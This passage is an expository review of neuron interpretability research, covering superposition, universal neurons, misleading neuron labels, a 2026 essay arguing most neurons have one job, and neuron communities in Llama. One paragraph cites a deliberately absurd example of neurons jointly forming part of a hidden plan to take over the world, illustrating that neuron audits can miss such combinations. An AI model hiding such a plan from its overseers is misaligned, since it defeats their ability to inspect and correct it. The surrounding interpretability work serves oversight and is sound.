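The results were different for narrower features. The researchers probed for 21 compound words, such as "social security", that mean something different from their parts. Many single neurons could distinguish a compound almost perfectly from other phrases containing one of its words. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", presumably the start of "Covenant". In a sample of ten billion tokens, 16 of the 20 examples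 that activated it most strongly were fragments of German words beginning with "Schönhe", so a person who read only those examples would have given the neuron a different label.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, searched for meaningful neurons without choosing features in advance. They expected neurons that recur in separate training runs to be easier to interpret. They ran 100 million tokens through five copies of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, that differed only in their random starting weights. For each neuron in one copy, they found its highest correlation with any neuron in each other copy, then subtracted the highest correlation they got after randomly rotating that other copy's neurons. They called a neuron universal if the average difference was above 0.5. About 1.3% of neurons (1,253 of 98,304) passed in the medium-sized version,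 and about 4% passed in the small version.

Universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as we would expect if each had one uncommon trigger. Most have a clear meaning, but it is seldom a high-level trait. The most common kind responds to a particular word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, there is a neuron that responds to the letter and, less strongly, to tokens that begin with it. Other neurons depend on the previous token or on the position in the text. Some respond to medical writing or to places in Canada or Japan.

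Some neurons are easier to describe by their effect on the output than by what activates them. In the later layers, almost all universal neurons raise or lower the probability of certain groups of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. Forcing one neuron in the last layer to higher values generally made the model's next-token predictions less certain but hardly changed the ranking of the candidate tokens. A neuron like this can have a single function without detecting any trait of the text.

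Gurnee and colleagues take the low share of universal neurons as further evidence that the single neuron is the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. The inference is weak, because a neuron can have a clear meaning in one copy and still have no counterpart in another, which might divide the same work differently among its neurons.

### Superposition

The prevailing explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition. If a network encodes more features than it has neurons, it can't give each feature a neuron of its own, and some neurons must contribute to several. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated this in networks small enough to analyse completely. The input x lists the strengths of several invented features, each of which can be zero most of the time. The network compresses x into a shorter list h and then tries to recover it:

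h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU turns negative values into zero. Each column of W is the direction for one feature. Wᵀh gives a readout for each feature, which measures how far h points in that feature's direction, and b is a list of constants.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network represented depended on how often they were present. When they were always present, it represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

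In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others 144 degrees. The cosines of these angles are 0.31 and −0.81. If the directions have length 1 and the features are numbered around the pentagon, the readouts are:

| Active features | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.5 | −1.62 | −0.5 |
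| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When only feature 1 is active, its neighbours still have readouts of 0.31. A small threshold removes this interference. With b = −0.31 for every feature, ReLU leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the rest. The network can bring the 0.69 back to 1 by making all the directions about 20% longer and lowering b to −0.45.

The same threshold also works when features 1 and 2 are both active, but it fails for features 1 and 3. Their directions partly cancel, so each has a readout of only 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them, has a readout of 0.62. The threshold therefore removes both active features and keeps feature 2, which is inactive. Of the ten possible pairs, the five that aren't neighbours all fail in this way.

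The scheme therefore works only when features rarely occur together. Suppose each of the five features appears independently in 1% of inputs. Then about 5% of inputs contain exactly one feature and only 0.1% contain more than one. If each appears in 10% of inputs, 33% contain exactly one and 8% contain more. If each appears in half of inputs, 81% contain at least two. The network would then perform better if it represented two features properly and ignored the rest.

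Without the ReLU, superposition would never be worthwhile. For that case, *Toy Models of Superposition* gives the loss as roughly

L ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and Wᵢ its direction. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows when their directions overlap. Because the overlap is squared, a negative one costs as much as a positive one. ReLU changes this by turning negative readouts into zero, so a negative overlap costs nothing when only one feature is active, and b can cancel small positive overlaps.

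Neither hidden neuron has a single meaning in the pentagon. If feature 1 points along the first neuron's axis, then features 1, 2 and 5 make that neuron positive, and features 3 and 4 make it negative. Rotating the pentagon would change the mixture, but five features can't each have their own neuron when there are only two neurons. Real layers have thousands of dimensions and room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

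*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) trained similar toy networks with 1,000 features and found that they tended to represent the more frequent features better. This may be related to how CLIP has neurons for very famous people and uses combinations of neurons for others, though a toy network with invented features can't establish that.

The compound words in Pythia are better evidence that real models use superposition. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all respond to "social security". Each also responds to many unrelated phrases, which mostly differ from neuron to neuron. Adding up the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the sample. Compound words also meet the condition from the pentagon, because only one pair of words can end at any position in a text, so two of these features never occur at the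 same position.

Superposition explains how a neuron could respond to unrelated things, but it doesn't show that any particular neuron does. Someone who fails to see what a neuron's examples have in common will also call it polysemantic. Cammarata's audits raise this possibility for language models, and it also applies to a well-known image-network neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

### Labels that mislead

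The opposite mistake is to see a single meaning where there is none. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an older language model from Google. They used "neuron" to mean one of the 768 numbers with which the model's final layer represents a sentence, not a unit of the feed-forward part. Among questions from the website Quora, the top examples for neuron 221 were all about the meaning of a song. Among passages from Wikipedia, they were sentences that began with a date and described an event. Among passages from novels, they described people taking objects out of bags and pockets. Someone who looked at only one of these datasets could have labelled the neuron confidently, but each dataset would have led to a different label.

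The researchers then took the ten top sentences for each of 25 neurons and 33 random directions. Two people looked for a pattern in each set of ten, without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or drawn at random. Both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, 82% of the random directions and 14% of the sets drawn at random. Across four collections of text, a neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

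Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT places similar sentences close together. As a result, the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours and share a theme. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the theme changes with the dataset. A theme shared by those sentences is therefore no evidence that the direction is special.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the rotation test on AlexNet, where random directions did much worse than neurons, because the two studies measured different things. Bau and colleagues compared each unit with fixed labels across a whole image collection, while readers in the BERT study could accept any pattern they noticed in ten examples. The units also differ, since BERT's sentence coordinates are more like those of the residual stream, which has no natural axes.

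Automatic labels can be wrong in similar ways. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used each label to predict the neuron's activations on ten texts, five with top activations and five random ones. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 labels that scored at least 0.8, a score reached by only 0.6% of the neurons.

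For each label, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences. They also searched a large body of text for phrases that activated the neuron and checked whether these fit the label. The neurons were active on only 64% of the phrases that should have activated them, and only 50% of the phrases that did activate them fit the label. A neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Higher-scoring labels did no better on this test than lower-scoring ones.

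The 50% figure may make the labels look slightly worse than they are, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, however weak. A label could therefore fail even if it correctly described the neuron's strong activations. The low threshold is less likely to explain the failures on phrases that fit the label, because the neuron wasn't active at all on those phrases.

A bad label can still score highly because the score depends on so few texts. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is labeled "2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.5%, so the mistake will almost never lower the score.

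They also tested whether the neurons have the effects that their labels imply. For a neuron labeled as detecting years, they could run the prompt "The year after 2023 is", replace the neuron's activation with the one it had on a different prompt, and see whether the prediction changed to match. They found little or no such effect. The labels could still be right, because other neurons may supply the same information, as in Shilov and colleagues' group of six.

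A label can also be roughly right but too narrow. One neuron in the Pythia study seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, but less than half of its activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings. It still scored above 0.95 on a measure that combines false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect, because the test compared titles with randomly chosen tokens, which are rarely part of a heading.

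### Checking a label

More recent work relies less on top examples. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2025) describe a neuron by what it contributes to the output. Neither its direct contribution nor its overall effect revealed its function, so they isolated the part of the effect that passes through attention in later layers. For each neuron, this part is significant for fewer than 2% of images. Describing neurons this way avoids the risk of labeling a pattern that later layers don't use.

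*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) follows five newly trained copies of GPT-2 to check whether neurons last through training. It finds that universal neurons appear early and that over 80% of them remain universal at later checkpoints. Ablating them significantly increases the loss. This is good evidence that the neurons matter and aren't accidents of a single run, but it doesn't test whether anyone has described them correctly.

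Showing that a neuron responds to a single thing requires a label that predicts activations its author hasn't seen. The test is stricter with passages from the whole activation range, which Shabalin and Piotrowski used, than with only the passages that activate the neuron most. The two poles of a gated neuron also need separate labels, because a reader who sees their examples mixed together could call the neuron polysemantic even if each pole had a single clear meaning.

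## Were the neurons that seem to mix unrelated things misread?

A few striking neurons did much to convince researchers that networks pack unrelated features together. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that he and others misread these neurons. He helped make the original case before he joined Goodfire. His working hypothesis is now that people can understand most neurons directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder or similar tool to untangle them.

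### The cat and car neuron

The best-known case is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* shows that cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars all activate it. It also gives the usual explanation at the time, that cats and cars had no relevant feature in common, as far as anyone could tell, and the neuron just happened to respond to both.

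When Cammarata looked at the images again, he thought they might all show a V shape, which he saw both in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car at an angle. On this view, researchers misread the neuron because they described it in terms of objects. *I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata's advice to try describing a neuron without using groups of nouns. He also says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that each respond to a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

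The V shape explains why the neuron responds to some things that are neither cats nor cars. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train activate it, and that round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds V-shaped flames and fox faces. These examples are better evidence for the V shape than the cats and cars are, because a neuron for cats or cars would not be expected to respond to them. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* mentions two things that don't activate the neuron, a dobermann's face and a snail's shell. They are less informative, since a neuron for cats or cars wouldn't respond to them either.

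The cat legs are harder to explain. A walking cat's legs may form a V, but so do many other things if one looks for it. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they share the V shape. The revision doesn't settle how much the object matters. If only the shape counts, a V on a cat and the same V on a pool table should activate the neuron equally.

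### Growing or packing

Cammarata's main example of recursive generalization is a neuron in a language model that at first detected the letters "iy". It grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He compares this to a tree branch that sprouts smaller branches. The idea goes back to the 2021 paper on CLIP's multimodal neurons, which he co-wrote before he had watched neurons develop during training. He has since watched them develop, and reports that the idea holds everywhere he has looked.

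Superposition can put features on the same neuron whether or not they are related, so it gives no reason to expect a neuron's meaning to grow by small steps during training. If meaning does grow that way, "diy" should activate the neuron before "do it yourself" does. Retraining the network several times could also help distinguish the two explanations. Many of the same combinations should recur if they reflect real similarity, but they should change from run to run if the packing is arbitrary.

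The explanations also differ in their predictions for networks with fewer neurons. Superposition predicts more mixing of unrelated things. Cammarata trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly understandable at every size. In the smaller versions, one neuron might cover many kinds of car, while the larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars.

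His strongest evidence comes from changing the architecture. When he and his colleagues first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He has now trained a version with design improvements from later networks, and he judges 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable. Because the model's size and training data stayed the same, a simple shortage of neurons can't explain why the original layer was so hard to interpret. But InceptionV1 only sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, and a language model has to represent far more, so superposition could still matter in language models.

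Cammarata also withdraws an example of superposition that he and Chris Olah found in 2019. They had seen a car feature spread into a set of neurons for dogs, and concluded that the network stored it there for later layers to recover. He now says that no later neuron reads this combination, and that he knows of no published circuit in which later neurons recover a feature this way. The same doubt applies to the three Pythia neurons for "social security", since a successful probe doesn't show that later layers combine their activations. But recursive generalization doesn't obviously explain why each of those neurons also responded to so many unrelated phrases.

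Evidence against superposition is not enough to show that each neuron has a single meaning. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways a neuron can have several meanings. In one, a network has enough dimensions for all its features but doesn't line them up with its neurons, as in the earlier example of neurons B and C.

Some neurons seem to mix unrelated things only because people haven't recognised what the inputs have in common. Cammarata found a neuron in a large language model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to strings in Base64, a code that represents data as ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols. When he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" there too. In Base64, "pro" on its own becomes "cHJv", so the connection isn't visible in the encoded text. This discovery is more convincing than the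 V shape, because decoding follows fixed rules and leaves little room for interpretation.

### What the audits counted

The essay's most widely quoted figure is that 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Cammarata estimates that another 7% have two related jobs and that 2–4% are not yet understood. He says models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, gave similar results, and leaves the details to a companion paper. He contrasts these figures with those from a 2023 OpenAI project he had started, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

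The OpenAI project had GPT-4 predict a neuron's activations from its label, then scored the label by the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This method penalises any label that leaves something out. Suppose a neuron's activations on six tokens are 0, 8, 0, 0, 8 and 0. A label that covers both active tokens can score 1. If the label covers only the first, GPT-4 would predict something like 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and the correlation falls to 0.63. The score is the same whether the missing token is closely related to the first or unrelated to it.

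A neuron could also score low because its label was poor. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and that its scores improved when it was made to come up with counterexamples and revise its explanations. It also points out that a neuron might represent a single concept that people have no word for. The 1.7% therefore measures how often GPT-4 wrote a good label, and many of the other neurons may have had a meaning that its labels didn't capture.

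Cammarata's audits asked a different question and allowed for related offshoots:

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Cammarata, 2026 | Cammarata, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| What they counted | neurons | neurons | neuron poles |
| Sample | all 307,200 | 500 at random | preliminary audits |
| Standard | label predicts activations | one main meaning | one main job, often with small offshoots |
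| Share that passed | 1.7% | about 70% | about 90% |

The second column of results, which Hindustan Times reports, allows the fairest comparison because it covers the same model, GPT-2 XL, in both years. The model's neurons can't have become clearer, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a looser standard or both. Sampling error matters much less, since with 500 neurons it would normally shift the result by no more than about four percentage points. The comparison with Qwen3-32B has two further differences, because that model is newer and the audit counted poles instead of whole neurons. *I Can See Everything* also warns that 1.7% and 90% aren't directly comparable.

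Cammarata acknowledges that the exact share depends on how many of a neuron's weak activations one counts. He describes a neuron for the *Titanic* whose weaker activations include stories about other voyages, steam engines and other technologies of the period. Some of its activations that seemed unrelated occurred where the next word was "boat", which his tool had missed because it analyzed only the preceding text. In the fairly small sets he examined more closely, he puts the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%, counting only strong activations.

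Some evidence suggests that strong activations account for most of what neurons contribute to a model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski built simplified versions of several models in which only the most active neuron poles in a layer contributed to its output. The predictions were poor at first, but after they trained one linear correction to the layer's output, the predictions were closer to the original model's than those of a version that used transcoders. An audit that ignores weak activations may therefore still cover most of the neurons' contribution, but it would be less useful to someone who needs to know everything that can activate a particular neuron.

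### Transcoders that rediscover neurons

Researchers built transcoders largely because they thought single neurons were too hard to interpret, but many transcoder units turn out to be close copies of neurons. Like a neuron, a transcoder unit has input and output weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski called a unit a neuron feature if both closely matched those of the same neuron pole, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7.

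Across 13 transcoders for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, neuron features were rare in early layers but accounted for over half of the activations in late ones. In the late layers of the smallest Gemma model, with one billion parameters, they made up 5.9% of the transcoder's units and 57.9% of its activations. In the late layers of the largest, with 27 billion, the figures were 37.1% and 82.8%.

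If a transcoder unit corresponds to something real in the model, training a second transcoder from different random weights should produce it again. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained such pairs for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, and in most cases more than half of the units that recurred were neuron features. In a transcoder with a million units, only about 22,000 recurred, which is close to the layer's 20,480 neuron poles. Many of the rest had barely moved from their random starting weights. But with a different type of transcoder, many units recurred without matching any neuron, and the researchers don't know what these represent.

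Some of the neuron features clearly affect the output. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. When Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the contributions of the transcoder units that matched these neurons, accuracy on addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%.

These results support Cammarata's claim that neurons are meaningful parts of the network's mechanism, but they are weaker evidence that each neuron has one meaning. A feed-forward layer's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, so copying the neurons is a good way to imitate the layer, whatever those neurons respond to. In the Gemma layer, a neuron feature was also typically active only about a third as often as its neuron, in a subset of the same contexts. The transcoder may have left out many of the neuron's weaker activations, which tend to be harder to interpret.

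The same researchers found a case where individual neurons seem to be the wrong unit of analysis. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons in one layer were active, and each had several meanings. There was no separate neuron for red, but the transcoder had units that combined two to four neurons and responded only to red.

### How loose is "one job"?

IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

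Each step in the chain from "iy" to "do it yourself" is small, but the first and last members have almost nothing in common. Small steps can connect nearly anything. "Bank" leads to "piano" through "river", "fish" and "scales", yet few people would say that a neuron for banks and pianos had one meaning.

Cammarata thinks the number of meanings isn't very important. He cares more about why they share a neuron, and thinks we should treat a neuron with two or three related meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. That makes sense for explaining how the network learned, but it helps less for using the neuron as a warning sign, because an alarm for "iy" would still go off whenever someone wrote "do it yourself".

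Other researchers report neurons that are hard to describe even by a loose standard. *DUNE* (2026) presents a method for splitting neurons into more specific subunits, and illustrates it with three neurons from a very small Gemma model (270 million parameters). One responds to both web styling and conversational prose, another to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and a third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. Perhaps someone could find a V shape here too, but these groupings don't look like the coarse categories that Cammarata found in small image networks. But three examples from one layer can't show how common such neurons are.

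The neuron for mathematics and everyday prose scored 0.93, the highest of the three, on an automatic test of how well a description fits a neuron. A description can apparently score well on such a test even when the neuron responds to several kinds of text.

In *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, Nordfors (2026) reaches a conclusion about single neurons that seems almost the opposite of Cammarata's. Nordfors studied relational patterns that can occur in any subject, such as a tipping point. In Qwen3.8-27B, he found that most neurons contribute to several patterns, topics and languages, and few are specific to one. He therefore looks for meaning in large sets of neurons. When he silenced the set for the tipping point, about 4% of the model's neurons, the model could no longer name this pattern in a text about a collapsing ecosystem but still gave ecology as the subject.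 Silencing the same number of random neurons didn't have this effect.

This experiment is hard to assess because Nordfors doesn't explain how he chose the sets. The model's answers also suggest that he disturbed more than one pattern. When he silenced the tipping-point neurons, the model described the text as "complete nonsense" and its subject as "Ecological Nonsense".

Nordfors's disagreement with Cammarata is partly about what counts as a mixture. Nordfors describes one unusually specialised neuron that is mostly active on tipping points, and slightly on ecology, thermodynamics and collective behaviour, subjects where tipping points often come up. He still considers it a mixture, while by Cammarata's standard it would have one main job with a few related ones. They would still disagree about other neurons, because Nordfors says that most are much less specialised than this one.

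Nanda also objects that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times gives a deliberately absurd example, in which a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks together form part of a plan to take over the world. Correct labels for both neurons wouldn't reveal this. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons, which form about 105 billion pairs, so nobody could check them all by hand. It also isn't safe to ignore the 2–4% of poles that Cammarata's audit didn't explain, because in a model with a million neurons that would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles.

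Cammarata expects the task to get easier as researchers make progress because, as in a jigsaw puzzle, each piece limits what the remaining ones can be. He also argues that bigger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. The neuron features in larger Gemma models fit this loosely, but they don't show that the neurons have narrower meanings. Even if he is right, a nearly complete map might still miss a rare and dangerous combination.

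Others doubt that there has been much progress. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. According to the same summary, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. This is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, since researchers can recognise what activates a neuron without knowing how the network computes its activation or how later layers use it. *I Can See Everything* quotes a post that counts Leo Gao among those who thought the essay merely fine, and IBTimes UK says that Eliezer Yudkowsky replied with a critical parable.

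### Testing whether the unity is real

A person who considers enough descriptions can find one that fits almost any set of examples. Suppose a vague description such as "has a pointed part" fits half of all pictures. The chance that it fits ten random pictures is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. But someone who considers 1,000 such descriptions, each independent of the others, has a 62% chance of finding at least one that fits all ten. The chance that the description they found also fits ten new random pictures is still only about 1 in 1,000. So a label needs testing on examples that nobody used to find it.

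That still isn't enough to show that a neuron responds to one thing. The description "cats or cars" would also succeed on new pictures, as long as most of those that activate the neuron show cats or cars. To test the V shape, one needs pictures on which the two descriptions disagree:

| | V shape | No V shape |
|---|---|---|
| Cat or car | both predict activity | only "cats or cars" predicts activity |
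| Neither | only "V shape" predicts activity | neither predicts activity |

The pool table, the bullet train and the flames are in the lower left, and they support Cammarata. Curled-up cats and cars seen from the side would test the upper right. If these also activate the neuron, it responds to something about cats and cars besides the V. Whoever sorts the pictures should not know the activations, because knowing them would make it tempting to find a V in the cat's legs. The size of the response also matters, because "V-shape neuron" is a misleading name if a V on a pool table produces only a tenth of the activation that a V on a cat does.

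The best test of recursive generalization would use training checkpoints. At a checkpoint where the neuron responds to "iy" and "diy" but not yet to "do it yourself", researchers could list phrases it seems likely to respond to later. They could then compare its later activations on these phrases with its activations on equally common, unrelated ones. If the neuron extends to related phrases, the listed ones should activate it more strongly, whereas packing by superposition would give them no particular advantage. Predicting the phrases in advance would provide much stronger evidence than explaining the chain afterwards.

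The audits also need a control. Researchers could take pairs of neurons with clearly different meanings, combine each pair's top examples into one list, and give auditors these mixed lists along with lists from single neurons, without saying which are which. If the auditors find one main job in 90% of the real lists but only 10% of the mixed ones, their standard is useful. If they also find one in 80% of the mixed lists, the 90% mostly reflects how good people and language models are at finding connections. The BERT study suggests this is a serious risk, since its readers found patterns for random directions about as often as for neurons.

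All these tests require researchers to decide in advance which inputs to use and how strong an activation must be to count. Cammarata is reluctant to set one standard for all neurons because he thinks each neuron's natural range of activation is informative. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) argues that reading neurons directly can become a proper measurement if researchers specify the set of inputs, the unit and the conditions under which the reading is valid. Others can then repeat the measurement on new inputs, at another checkpoint or in another model with the same architecture. The cut-off could still differ from neuron to neuron, as long as researchers set it before they see the test results.

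## Do groups of neurons work together as units?

Even if every neuron had one main job, some jobs might need several neurons. In the Gemma model that translated the Russian word for "red", combinations of two to four neurons stood for the colour, but no single neuron did. To show that a network uses a group of neurons as a unit, researchers have to find the group and then check that its neurons do something together.

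Finding groups of neurons is easy, because a clustering algorithm returns groups even when the data has none. K-means, a common one, sorts numbers into k groups so that each number is close to its group's average. Given the whole numbers from 1 to 12 and k = 3, it returns 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12, although the numbers are evenly spaced.

To check that clusters aren't an artifact of the algorithm, researchers run the same algorithm on a shuffled copy of the data. If the clusters there are just as good, the original clusters aren't evidence of real structure. Clusters that beat this baseline reflect a real pattern, but researchers still need ablation or steering to find out whether the network uses it, just as they do for single neurons.

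### Early searches for modules

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for groups in the weights of image classifiers. They treated each neuron as a point and each weight between two neurons as a link, whose strength is the size of the weight regardless of its sign. An algorithm then divided the neurons into k groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. To measure how well this worked, they used the normalised cut, or n-cut:

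n-cut = sum over all groups of (link strength leaving the group ÷ total link strength of its neurons)

The n-cut divided by k is the average share of a group's link strength that leads out of the group. As a baseline, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer and split the shuffled network into groups in the same way.

In one test, researchers trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits, removed 90% of the weights and divided each network into ten groups. When training switched off random neurons at each step, the average n-cut was 6.69, against 7.42 for shuffled copies. All ten networks had lower n-cuts than all 320 of their shuffled copies, so chance does not explain the difference. But the difference is small, with about 67% of a group's link strength leading out of the group, compared with 74% after shuffling. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular*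 (2020), which reports similar experiments, calls the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

The result also depended on the number of groups. When Filan and colleagues used only two, none of the networks separated significantly better than its shuffled copies. Some networks had an n-cut near zero, which looks like almost perfect separation, but only because a few neurons had become nearly disconnected from the rest, so the researchers retrained those networks.

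They had more success linking the groups to the task. They trained some networks on pictures of two digits side by side, where the answer was the last digit of their sum. A network can process the two halves of each picture separately before combining them. These networks were more clusterable, relative to their shuffled copies, than networks trained on pairs of the same digit. But because the method uses only the weights, it can't identify what any particular group does.

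*Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) starts from what neurons do in two older Google language models, Switch Transformer and T5. Switch Transformer is a mixture of experts, a design that divides a layer's neurons into groups called experts and uses only some of the experts for each token. T5 has no such groups, so the researchers sorted the neurons in each layer into 16 groups after training, without changing how the model works.

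They gave the models 576 small yes-or-no tests. Most were about which of two senses a word had, and the others covered facts and standard language tasks. For each test, they found the 1% of neurons in a layer whose activations best predicted the answer, and checked whether these neurons were concentrated in a few experts.

Switch Transformer's experts were more specialised than random groups of the same neurons, but the random groups came much closer on word senses than on language tasks. On one measure of concentration, the experts scored 0.219 for the language tasks, while the random groups scored 0.003. For word senses the scores were 0.354 and 0.226, so the random groups looked almost two-thirds as specialised as the experts. This is probably because the same neurons do well on many of the word-sense tests, so a random group that contains several of them will look specialised in all of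 those tests.

Zhang and colleagues also disturbed the 3% of experts most relevant to a function, and performance fell almost to the level of guessing. Disturbing the same number of individually selected neurons lowered performance less, which is good evidence that the groups matter as groups.

The experts' functions had largely settled after about 15% of training, and those of single neurons after about 75%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model first builds coarse modules and then refines the neurons within them. This resembles the broad-to-narrow order in Saxe and colleagues' theory, but part of the difference in timing may be statistical, because an expert's score is an average over its neurons, and averages usually fluctuate less than the individual values.

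These groups don't necessarily match human categories. *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models* (2023) grouped neurons with similar input weights and compared how active each group was on eight language tasks. One group was very active on a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, but hardly active on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Another group was active on all eight tasks.

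### Searching without a list of jobs

Zhang and colleagues chose the functions first and then looked for the neurons. Shilov and colleagues instead searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that are repeatedly influential on the same inputs, which they call neuron communities, and then asked what each community does. They used ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, plus about 500,000 more to cover behaviours they already expected to depend on few neurons.

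For each prompt, they looked only at the last token, where the model predicts what comes next. They gave every neuron an attribution score, which estimates its influence on the prediction:

score = |h × ∂ log p / ∂h|

Here h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's most likely token. The derivative measures how fast log p changes as the activation changes. Multiplying it by h estimates how much log p would fall if the activation were set to zero. With an activation of 2 and a derivative of 0.3, the score is 0.6. If the estimate is right, removing that neuron would lower a probability of 0.8 to about 0.44.

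For each prompt, Shilov and colleagues kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, or 150 neurons in total. They checked the score against earlier work on arithmetic and found that it recovered 17 of 28 known addition neurons. They then built a graph that links two neurons if they are influential on the same prompts more often than expected by chance.

Simply counting shared prompts would not work, because two neurons that are each influential very often will coincide often even if they have nothing to do with each other. Suppose one neuron is influential on 1% of the ten million prompts and another on 2%. If they were independent, they would coincide on about

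10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2,000 prompts

The typical random variation in such a count is roughly its square root, here about 45. If the neurons actually coincide on 3,000 prompts, the excess is

z = (3,000 − 2,000) ÷ 44.7 ≈ 22

This z-score means the count exceeds what chance predicts by 22 times the typical variation. Shilov and colleagues kept a link only if its z-score was at least 8 and the neurons coincided at least five times. The threshold has to be high because the 30 layers contain about 430,000 neurons, which form more than 92 billion pairs. If the counts followed a bell curve, a threshold of 3 would let through about 125 million pairs by chance, and a threshold of 8 would let through almost none.

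A high z-score is strong evidence that two neurons are related, but the relationship may be weak. With this many prompts, the two neurons in the example would reach a z-score of 8 with about 2,360 coincidences, only 18% more than expected by chance.

The z-score also doesn't show why the neurons coincide. About a quarter of the prompts came from mathematical texts. Suppose both neurons are influential only on these, one on 4% of them and the other on 8%, which is still 1% and 2% of all prompts. If they are independent within the mathematical texts, they will coincide on 8,000 prompts. That gives a z-score of 134, even though the neurons have nothing in common except some connection to mathematics.

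To turn the graph into groups, Shilov and colleagues used the Leiden algorithm, which looks for the division of the neurons with the highest total score. In the version they used, each group contributes

sum of the z-scores inside the group − γ × number of pairs in the group

where a pair without a link has a z-score of zero. A group is therefore worth forming if the average z-score among its members is above γ, which sets how fine the division is. At γ = 32, a pair with a z-score of 22 would not form a group of its own. The two mathematical neurons would at γ = 128, but not at 256.

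No single value works for every purpose, so the researchers ran the algorithm with six values from 32 to 1,024 and pooled the results. They removed 17 "always on" neurons, which were influential on more than 20% of prompts, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

### Removing a group and keeping only the group

At this stage, the communities are only candidates. Shilov and colleagues tested them on another ten million prompts by changing the model and measuring how much its prediction changed. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original probabilities p and the new probabilities q:

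KL = Σ p log(p/q)

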